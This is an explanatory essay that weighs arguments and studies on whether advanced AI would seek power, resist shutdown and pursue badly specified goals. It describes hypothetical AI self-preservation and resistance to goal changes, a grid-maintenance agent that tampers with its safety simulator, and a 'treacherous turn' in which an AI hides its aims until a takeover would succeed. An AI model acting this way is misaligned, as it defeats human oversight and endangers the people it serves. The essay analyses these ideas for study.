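They use a standard model called a **Markov decision process**. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards are multiplied by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step the agent has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects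 the most reward possible.

Many philosophers think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for the power an agent has in a state s:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s, and the average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

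Imagine a robot standing in a doorway. If it lets a technician switch it off, it stays in the state "off" forever. If it stays on, it enters a corridor, where it can choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The reward for "off" averages 1/2, so the robot's power there is 1/2. In the corridor, it can choose the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such random numbers averages 3/4, so its power there is 3/4.

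Now suppose the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the doorway and the corridor don't matter. It can end up switched off or in one of the three rooms. If the rewards for these four outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four. With 99 rooms, staying on would be optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

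This depends on the robot giving weight to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the reward at the next step counts, so the robot compares "off" with the corridor and is equally likely to prefer either.

Turner and colleagues also prove a more general result that does not require random draws. For example, a reward function that gives 9 to "off" and 6, 3 and 1 to the rooms makes shutdown best. Swapping the rewards for "off" and the first room makes staying on best. Every arrangement that favors shutdown has its own partner that favors staying on, so staying on is at least as good as shutdown in at least half of the arrangements of the same rewards.

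Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a small environment much like the robot's. The robot example shows why, since each arrangement that favors shutdown has three partners, each favoring a different room. Of the 24 ways to arrange 9, 6, 3 and 1, six put the 9 on "off" and 18 put it on a room.

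The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, which ends if a ghost catches the player. Surviving leaves the player thousands of possible futures and dying leaves only one, so survival is the better choice under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

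All these theorems are about optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, where the agent can observe its current state. Turner and colleagues concede that in complicated environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to apply to real systems but have not proved it.

Their assumption about rewards matters more. If 18 of 24 arrangements favor staying on, the robot has a 75 percent chance of staying on only if all the arrangements are equally likely, and AI developers do not choose rewards at random. If they made "off" the most rewarding state in 90 percent of their robots, only 10 percent would resist shutdown, even with the same doorway and rooms. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

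They also did not prove that the robot would harm anybody. They conjectured that patient, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why agents that seek power in their sense take it from others.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even if something would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will probably pursue it. He writes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to pursue it, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway. When people say that a superintelligence "will be incentivized" to gain power, they may mean that power would be useful to it or that seeking power would be rational, and the first is much easier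 to show.

Some people reply that the drawbacks would be small for such a capable machine. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about the machine's desires, which according to the orthogonality thesis could be almost anything. If a machine's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

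To see what follows from rationality alone, Gallow assumes no knowledge of the machine's desires. He assigns each complete way the world could turn out a random number for how much the machine wants it. No outcome is favored on average, and knowing one number gives no information about the others. He then proves that in any one-off decision, the machine is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. For example, if its only options are to seize a power station or dance the Macarena, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

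With three or more options, the machine is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with very uncertain results is an average over many outcomes, so it is rarely the highest or the lowest, while an act with one certain result may have a very high value. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the machine has a 38, 33 and 29 percent chance of choosing each of three acts. The bias also does not obviously favor the goals on Bostrom's list. For example, making itself more intelligent may leave more to chance, because the machine cannot foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent.

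Gallow finds that decisions that unfold over time involve a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers the machine a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. It should take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all nine others. If its preferences are random, the chance of this is one in ten, so it will probably wait. Turner and colleagues found something similar.

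He also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose the machine will choose between A and B tomorrow, but if it changes its desires today, it will certainly choose A. It can then keep its desires and get A, keep them and get B, or change them and get A. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be its favorite, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

A bias toward keeping options open can lead a machine to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines a machine that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible sequences of choices, so a machine with random desires may well prefer to play. The bias also does not clearly favor killing everyone, because a world with other decision-makers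 may offer the machine more choices than an empty one.

Even if a bias toward an act is real, the act may still be very unlikely. Gallow points out that people picking a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to choose either.

These results depend heavily on how Gallow samples desires. When every outcome gets an independent random number, a machine that prefers a world with ten paperclips to one with nine is no more likely to prefer eleven to ten. But the goals people would want to give a machine usually concern a few features of the world, such as the number of paperclips or cured patients, and more energy and computing power often make them easier to achieve. Gallow has therefore shown that rationality alone does not lead to most of Bostrom's list, but not whether the machines people actually build will seek resources. He draws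 a similar lesson and calls for empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also argues that Bostrom's case needs more precision, in particular an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

### Does counting goals predict behavior?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticized the mathematical approach in a 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and returned to it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He argues that to support a prediction of catastrophe, one must show that machines are likely to seek so much power that success would permanently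 disempower humanity, not just that they will want some power.

A machine with the wrong goals might lack Thorstad's scruples, but he replies that goals can be wrong to very different degrees. A machine that values green tea slightly too much has a flawed goal, but it would not overthrow people for tea. To be dangerous, a machine would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm to them.

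Thorstad thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues do little to show that machines will be like this. By their definition, an agent seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek power too. A tendency to resist shutdown would make it harder to stop a machine that was trying to disempower humanity, but it does not show that a machine would try to do so.

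Thorstad also questions the practice of counting states. Suppose engineers replace the robot's single "off" state with 97 connected states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where it harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. The robot can now end up in one of these 97 states or in one of the three rooms, so if the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, it will choose Dreamland 97 times out of 100. If this works, engineers have an easy solution to the problem of shutdown. If it fails because an intelligent robot would see that all 97 states are much the same, then we can't predict what the robot will do by counting states, and the original comparison of one "off" state with three rooms doesn't support a prediction either.

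A defender of the theorems could say that only differences that matter to the agent should count. The three rooms might stand for outcomes as different as a cured disease and a wrecked city, while the dream states differ only in which sheep comes next. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing which differences the agent cares about, and so knowing something about its goals.

Thorstad's other objection concerns the shuffled rewards. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 would make some crime his favorite option, the same three-quarters as for the robot. That doesn't mean he had a 75 percent chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his ability to learn what matters made some arrangements far more likely than others. Thorstad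 expects the same of an intelligent machine with reasonable, if imperfect, training. The objection shows that the fraction should not be read as a forecast. How much it should reassure people depends on how reliably training instills the intended values, which the theorems do not address.

### Can a rational agent abandon its goal?

Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require even this. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality.

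In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She works toward her goal by painting all that day, but does not press the button. On the second day she does nothing, but she no longer has the goal, so she is not neglecting the means to anything she wants. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never means-irrational.

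A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she can see that she must keep the goal to get one. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and answer that when the failure comes, she no longer has the goal, so she never fails at a goal she has. The critic responds that not taking the necessary means is irrational, whenever the failure occurs. This seems the stronger position, since someone who throws away the only paintbrush she has for tomorrow's painting is irrational when she throws it away.

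How machines evaluate the future matters more for predicting what they will do. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, or switch to wanting cakes after the first day. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 10, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it may have no reason to keep its present goal. Another participant in the discussion observes that such a machine would want to give itself a goal that was very easy to satisfy.

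Southan says in the same discussion that preserving a goal "can be instrumentally rational, and usually is", and that the paper does not predict what AI systems will do. He finds it plausible that developers will build machines that judge the future by their present goals. But he notes that this is an assumption about particular machines, while Bostrom's thesis is meant to cover even very alien ones. The timing problem therefore limits how general the thesis can be, but gives little reason to expect a paperclip machine to let people edit its goal.

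### Some power or all of it

A machine can have a reason to want more computers without having enough reason to overthrow governments. Suppose it can either cooperate with people and keep a secure share of the world's resources, or try to seize everything, which would give it its best possible outcome if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If cooperation already provides 95 percent of that best outcome, as it might for a machine that wants to cure one disease, trying to seize everything is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 95 percent. But a machine that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might get only a thousandth as many by cooperating as it would by using the whole solar system. The attempt would then be worthwhile at any chance of success above one in a thousand.

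The agent with 32 paperclips falls at the cautious end of this range. It may always have some use for another computer, but if it is already 99.99 percent sure of its paperclips, it has almost nothing to gain from a war and a great deal to lose, so it would attack only if it were nearly certain to win. A machine that somewhat values human freedom has another reason to hold back, because it would count a takeover as a loss even if it won.

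These criticisms refute only the strong version of the thesis, that almost any goal gives a machine an overriding reason to take everything. Many of the goals people might give a machine would still provide some reason to stay running, keep the goal and gather resources. The overriding reason requires an open-ended goal, little concern for people and a good enough chance of succeeding. One machine that meets these conditions is enough to support Bostrom's "could", but "probably will" is justified only if developers are likely to build one.

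## How would a badly specified goal lead to catastrophe?

Almost nobody wants to build a machine with an open-ended goal and little concern for people. Bostrom's fourth premise is that developers could do so by mistake if they give it a goal that sounds harmless but leaves out something important. This would lead to an existential catastrophe only if the machine could do enormous damage and people could neither stop it nor recover afterwards.

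### Goals met to the letter

Bostrom uses the term **perverse instantiation** for achieving a goal as written in a way that defeats its purpose. In a summary of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile. Its designers imagine it telling jokes, but paralyzing people's faces in a permanent grin is more efficient. If they forbid it to touch facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers. Each correction rules out one bad solution but leaves others, perhaps including some that no human would think of.

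A superintelligent AI looks for the most effective way to reach its goal, and it may lack the habits of mind that stop people from even considering appalling methods. It has no motive to twist the goal to teach someone a lesson, as a genie in a folk tale might.

In a related failure that Bostrom calls **infrastructure profusion**, a machine with a modest-sounding goal builds a vast apparatus to pursue it. In one of his examples, a machine turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Designers could tell such a machine to stop once it is 95 percent sure of success, which would remove the reason for endless checking. Bostrom replies that it might still reach 95 percent in a way that people would not find sensible. This is a weaker worry, because for many goals an ordinary method would be good enough.

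In Bostrom's scenarios, the AI works well but has the wrong goal, whereas most faulty machines simply don't work. *Superintelligence 12*, from an online reading group that the researcher Katja Grace ran on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with a satellite navigator. A wrongly wired navigator will probably do nothing, but one given the wrong address will guide the driver very competently to the wrong place.

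Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might know what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it, such as making people smile. Similarly, a con artist understands what his victims want but doesn't aim to give it to them. Bostrom is answering the common objection that a superintelligence would surely know what its designers meant. A participant in the reading group offered a better version of this objection. If engineers can get a machine to pursue "make ten paperclips" as people understand it, they should also be able to add "and otherwise leave the world alone".

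This is a fair criticism of the grinning faces example, which fits a machine that executes code literally. Today's language models usually take instructions in their ordinary sense. But a system can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it, and developers have to train that motivation. If they do this by rewarding answers that look right to them, the system may learn to produce whatever they approve of. It would then behave well only as long as they could tell good work from bad.

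### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, exam results are a reasonable guide to what pupils know until a government pays schools by results and teachers drill pupils to pass the exam.

AI researchers call such a measure a **proxy**, something designers can specify that usually goes along with what they want. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the intended result, especially as the optimization becomes more powerful. For example, a student may have to study to raise her marks unless she is resourceful enough to tamper with them.

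In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This increases its reward but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. Current models sometimes tamper with tests in a similar way, usually with little harm. The danger in this example comes from the agent's competence, because an incompetent agent could hardly get a change to the grid's software accepted.

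### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically when an incomplete proxy goal does harm. In their model, people value several features of the world and prefer more of each, but resources are limited. A human gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of these features, and the robot keeps improving its score. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the robot could take resources from it and raise its score further.

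Suppose a town has 10 units of water a day and uses x units for crops and y for drinking. The value to the town is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, each extra unit for either use is worth less than the one before, and running out of water for either use is disastrous. The robot's proxy counts only x, the water used for crops.

| Water for crops (x) | Drinking water (y) | Value to the town (ln x + ln y) |
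|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At the start, 4 units of water are unused. The robot sends them to the crops, and the town's value doubles. After that, more water for crops means less to drink. The town is worse off than at the start once x passes about 9.47. Between the last two rows, the robot raises its score by 11 percent and takes 99 percent of the remaining drinking water. Anyone who checked only the early results would have seen the score and the town's value rise together, and might have concluded that the proxy was good.

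Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an omitted feature to its minimum is not always harmful. If the town's value were x + y, 10 units for crops and none for drinking would be as good as 5 of each. Under the original value function, if a separate pipe guaranteed 2 units of drinking water, the robot would stop at 8 units for crops and 2 for drinking, where the value is 2.77, still higher than at the start.

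Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, every fixed proxy that omits something eventually leads to disaster, however the robot optimizes it.

The theorem assumes that the robot optimizes without limit, that nobody changes the proxy, and that the proxy gives the omitted feature no weight. Suppose the town's robot instead gave drinking water a tenth of its proper weight, maximizing ln x + 0.1 ln y. It would settle at about 9.09 units for crops and 0.91 for drinking. That split is worth 2.11 to the town, well below the best possible 3.22 but above the starting value.

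Yudkowsky has compared a goal that is 90 percent right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct. Dialing that number does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. In the town example, his comparison fits a proxy that leaves out drinking water, but not one that gives it too little weight. Reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also questioned how far its results apply to current real-world settings, according to the summary of reviews from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

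One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the robot keep the features its proxy leaves out as they are. The town's robot would then keep 5 units for drinking and send 5 to the crops, which is the best possible result. But this requires a robot that can avoid affecting a large number of things nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is to let people update the proxy at regular intervals. At 9 and 1, one more unit of drinking water would do the town far more good than one more unit for crops, so people would tell the robot to provide more drinking water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining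 the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

People must also remain able to change the proxy, but if Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, a capable machine may have a reason to stop them.

### How much would designers have to specify?

If people can't correct a goal later, they have to get it right at the start. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about people's preferences a safe goal would need to contain. They consider goals that reward outcomes, such as curing cancer, rather than particular actions, such as copying what a doctor does. Rewarding outcomes is attractive because designers don't have to know how to achieve them, but it leaves the agent free to use extreme methods.

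Their result has roughly this form:

information needed ≥ K / p

K grows with the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. Dividing by p allows for safe outcomes that turn out to be impossible. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, designers need about a million alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent like the one that runs the grid's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and designers might need millions or billions of outcomes.

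These enormous figures depend on the assumption that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Gallow made a similar assumption when he gave every outcome a random value. Human preferences are more regular than that, since someone who dreads one blackout will dread nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of equally good outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated to one another. They have therefore shown that designers could not make a capable agent safe by listing acceptable outcomes, but they haven't ruled out that the agent could learn a general rule from a moderate number of examples.

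Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with a poor proxy can do better than an agent that knows nothing if designers limit its capabilities by the right amount. Developers already do something like this when they keep a trained model close to its earlier version or stop training early. But a limited agent is less useful.

### When the reward is right and the lesson is wrong

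Even a perfectly written reward may not produce the intended goal. Suppose engineers train a robot to pick ripe apples by giving it a point for each ripe apple it picks and nothing for any other. In the training orchard, all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones are green, so a robot that has learned to pick red apples gets a perfect score. In an orchard where the apples stay green when ripe, the same robot picks none.

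*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) gives the usual terms for this distinction. A badly written objective, like the town robot's, is a problem of **outer alignment**. A mismatch between a well-written objective and the system's behavior, as with the apple robot, is a problem of **inner alignment**.

Rewriting the reward would not fix the apple robot, since the reward was already correct. More tests in the same orchard would not reveal the fault. The engineers would have to think of testing the robot in an orchard where color does not indicate ripeness. This also complicates the mathematical results, which assume that the machine optimizes the reward it was given. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training a system before they release it, so the released system is no longer explicitly optimizing any reward. It is an open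 question whether it behaves as if it were.

### Could one system gain a decisive lead?

People can limit the harm from a machine with a bad goal if they can switch it off, but the loss becomes existential if the machine gains a decisive strategic advantage, so that nobody can overrule it. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let someone rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

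Bostrom thinks a system is most likely to gain such a lead if AI improves very quickly after reaching human level, a transition often called a **takeoff**. As *Superintelligence 6* explains, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He considers a moderate or fast one more likely than a slow one. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

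rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Suppose people supply 10 units of effort a year, the system supplies a number of units equal to its level of intelligence, and recalcitrance is 10. At level 1, the system gains (10 + 1)/10 = 1.1 levels a year. At level 10, it supplies half the effort and gains 2 levels a year. Beyond this point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the system itself. At level 100, it gains 11 levels a year. But if recalcitrance has risen to 100 because the easy improvements are used up, it gains only 1.1 levels a year.

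Grace thought Bostrom's case for rapid growth was weak, and in 2014 she used Google's search engine to illustrate why. If Google's employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, making search 10 percent faster saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so the improvement barely speeds up the next one. By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent improvement to a system that did half of its developer's research would save 5 percent. Even then, as the writer Kevin Kelly argued, faster thinking may not speed up progress much if slower processes hold it back.

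A project's small size is another obstacle to dominating the world. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant argued that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it, because controlling a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano replied that a project with a budget of a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became 1,000 times more productive, and would account for only a modest share of world output if it became 10,000 times more productive. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, particularly if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

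Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards with superior technology conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others answered that disease and local allies helped the Spaniards. The example therefore doesn't show that superior technology alone is enough, though an AI system might also find human allies.

Progress may instead be gradual, with many companies and countries close behind one another. This would make it harder for one system to take over, because its rivals could resist. But a lead of a few months can still become a large gap in capability if progress speeds up. If systems double in capability every year, a six-month lead makes one system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Rivals can prevent this by copying the leader's advances or getting access to its system.

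A world with many AI systems is also safe only if some of them, or the people using them, can restrain the dangerous ones. People might lose influence slowly, without any one system taking over. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid change would leave institutions too little time for the slow trial and error they usually use to correct their mistakes.

### The treacherous turn

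Bostrom thinks a dangerous AI might behave well while it is weak, when people could stop it more easily. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage reprinted from his 2014 book, describes a **treacherous turn**, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to succeed, then pursues its own goal.

An AI can go from cooperating to attempting a takeover without any change in its goal. Suppose cooperation gives it 60 percent of the value of its best possible outcome, while a takeover would give it all of that value if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. It then does better to cooperate until its chance of success passes 60 percent. It is helpful and obedient when that chance is 1 percent, but has a reason to stop when it reaches 90 percent. An AI that cared about people would behave just as well at 1 percent, so good behavior at that stage is little evidence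 of which kind of AI it is.

The treacherous turn can also happen without a long deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving useful answers and earning money, so it has nothing to hide, and the sponsor is delighted. Later it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which serves the goal better.

Bostrom adds that years of experience with AI could mislead people. As self-driving cars become more intelligent, they have fewer accidents, and people may reasonably conclude that more intelligent AI is safer. He thinks this pattern could later reverse: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous."

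Danaher complains that this reasoning has "significant epistemic costs", because if a dangerous AI would behave well in tests, it is hard to see what evidence could ever show that an AI was safe. Testing is still useful, however, if dangerous AIs sometimes fail to imitate safe ones. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that an AI has a dangerous goal. If a dangerous AI fails each test one time in five and a safe one never fails, ten passes lower the chance to about 1.2 percent. If a dangerous AI passes every test as reliably as a safe one, the chance is still 10 percent after a thousand passes.

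Developers may also find and fix faults as they appear. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's argument because most known cases of AI systems exploiting badly written rewards have been harmless, and Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a fault once they identify it. In the town, someone who noticed the shortage at 9 and 1 could still correct the robot, though a correction at 9.99 and 0.01 might come too late for the inhabitants.

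Early correction works only if the fault shows before the stakes are high. A company that releases gradually stronger systems has a good chance of seeing one pursue a bad goal clumsily before another does so competently, because to escape detection a system would have to learn to hide the goal before it had noticeably affected the system's behavior. The chance is smaller if capabilities jump suddenly, or if the goal causes trouble only when a system has options that no weaker system had. A warning also helps little unless the company investigates the cause and is willing to delay the next system.

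## Do today's AI systems have goals, and do they behave as the argument predicts?

Bostrom's argument is about machines that have a final goal. Engineers can write a goal into a textbook agent, but they don't write one into a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Developers train the model to predict text, then train it further on answers and actions that people or automated checks approve of. The resulting system could have one stable goal, goals that change with the situation, or nothing that should be called a goal. Some theorists think they can settle the question by argument. They claim that any very capable agent would have to act as if it had a single goal.

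### Coherence and the money pump

An agent acts as if it maximized a utility function when an observer could assign every outcome a number such that the agent always picks the available outcome with the highest number. The agent need not contain these numbers itself. For a finite list of outcomes, the agent's preferences need to meet only two conditions. They must be **complete**, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and **transitive**, meaning that if it ranks x above y and y above z, it ranks x above z, and likewise for indifference. Choices between gambles require further conditions, and an agent that meets them all acts as if it maximized expected utility.

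The usual argument that a capable agent must meet these conditions is the money pump. Suppose a robot prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap one fruit for another that it prefers. If it has a banana, a trader can offer it an apple, then a cherry, then a banana, and collect a cent for each swap. The robot ends up with a banana again and three cents less, and the trader can start over. An agent clever enough to notice this would presumably fix its preferences. Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems would make consistent choices draws on this reasoning.

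Economists can use the same idea to measure how inconsistent someone is. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) defines the money pump in a shopper's records as

MP = Σ pₜ × (xₜ − x_σ(t))

Here pₜ is the price in week t, xₜ is the quantity the shopper bought that week, and σ(t) is the week that a trader pairs with week t. Suppose the shopper buys one loaf when bread costs $1 and three when it costs $2. In the cheap week, the trader sells the shopper one loaf and buys three, which costs a net $2. In the expensive week, the trader sells three and buys one, which brings in a net $4. The trader ends up with a $2 profit and no bread left over. If no pairing of the weeks yields a profit, the purchases fit a utility function of a standard form.

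Critics reply that an agent can avoid the pump without having a complete ranking. Suppose an agent prefers a job in Rome to the same job with $100 less pay, but has no view on whether either is better or worse than a job in Oslo. It might swap the Rome job for the Oslo one, then swap that for the worse-paid Rome job, and end up with $100 less. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson used a money pump to argue for completeness, then used completeness to help derive the other conditions. Elliott Thornley pointed out that the agent is safe if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the Rome job, it would refuse the worse-paid version. Sami Petersen turned this reply into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences.

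Perfect consistency also takes work, since a list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs to compare. An agent that rarely meets a swindler might lose less by tolerating a few inconsistencies than by finding and fixing them all. Adam Bales has argued along these lines that behaving like an expected utility maximizer can have large drawbacks and little benefit.

A utility function can also fit behavior so easily that the fit is no evidence of a goal. A robot that only twitches its left arm maximizes a function that gives 1 to a history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior in this way. The robot in the money pump loses out only if it cares about fruit and cents. If it enjoys trading, the three trades may be worth the three cents to it.

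Coherence also doesn't make a goal stable. A language model could be consistent within each conversation but rank outcomes as a cautious accountant in one and as a ruthless negotiator in the next. The money pump therefore gives a capable system some reason to remove inconsistencies that lose it resources, but it doesn't force the system to have one lasting goal. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat "AI preferences" as shorthand for coherent behavior and expect commercial pressure to make systems more coherent. Researchers can measure whether that is happening.

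### Preferences that grow more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose "A" would count as indifferent.

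They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering, and the chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a distance into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the distance is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. This formula fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

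Larger models also had fewer circular preferences like the fruit robot's. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. In the largest models, less than 1 percent were circular. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, and valued a situation according to where it was likely to lead. Asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60 percent of the time.

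Some of the preferences were unpleasant. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed, which resembles Bostrom's claim that an agent has reason to keep its goals. There was less support for his claim about power, since larger models did not like non-coercive power any more than smaller ones did, and were generally more opposed to gaining power by force.

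All this evidence concerns models' stated preferences. A model could also give consistent answers because it had learned from its training text how an AI would probably answer, and it might not act on any of those answers when carrying out tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found that different large models have similar preferences, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. They could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, which suggests that the ranking exists somewhere inside the model, but not that it governs what the model does over a long task. They write that their results do not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

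### Errors that grow more random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time. A system with the wrong goal should go wrong consistently, while a "hot mess" goes wrong in a different way on every attempt. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias here means the average error, as in statistics, not what it means in models of delegation. Suppose someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on a scale twice and gets readings of 72 and 78. The average reading is 75, so the bias is 5 and its square is 25. Each reading is 3 away from the average, so the variance is 9 and the total error is 25 + 9 = 34. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance, which here is 9/34, or 26 percent.

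Hägele and colleagues gave models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was not just because hard questions take longer, since the pattern also appeared when the researchers divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

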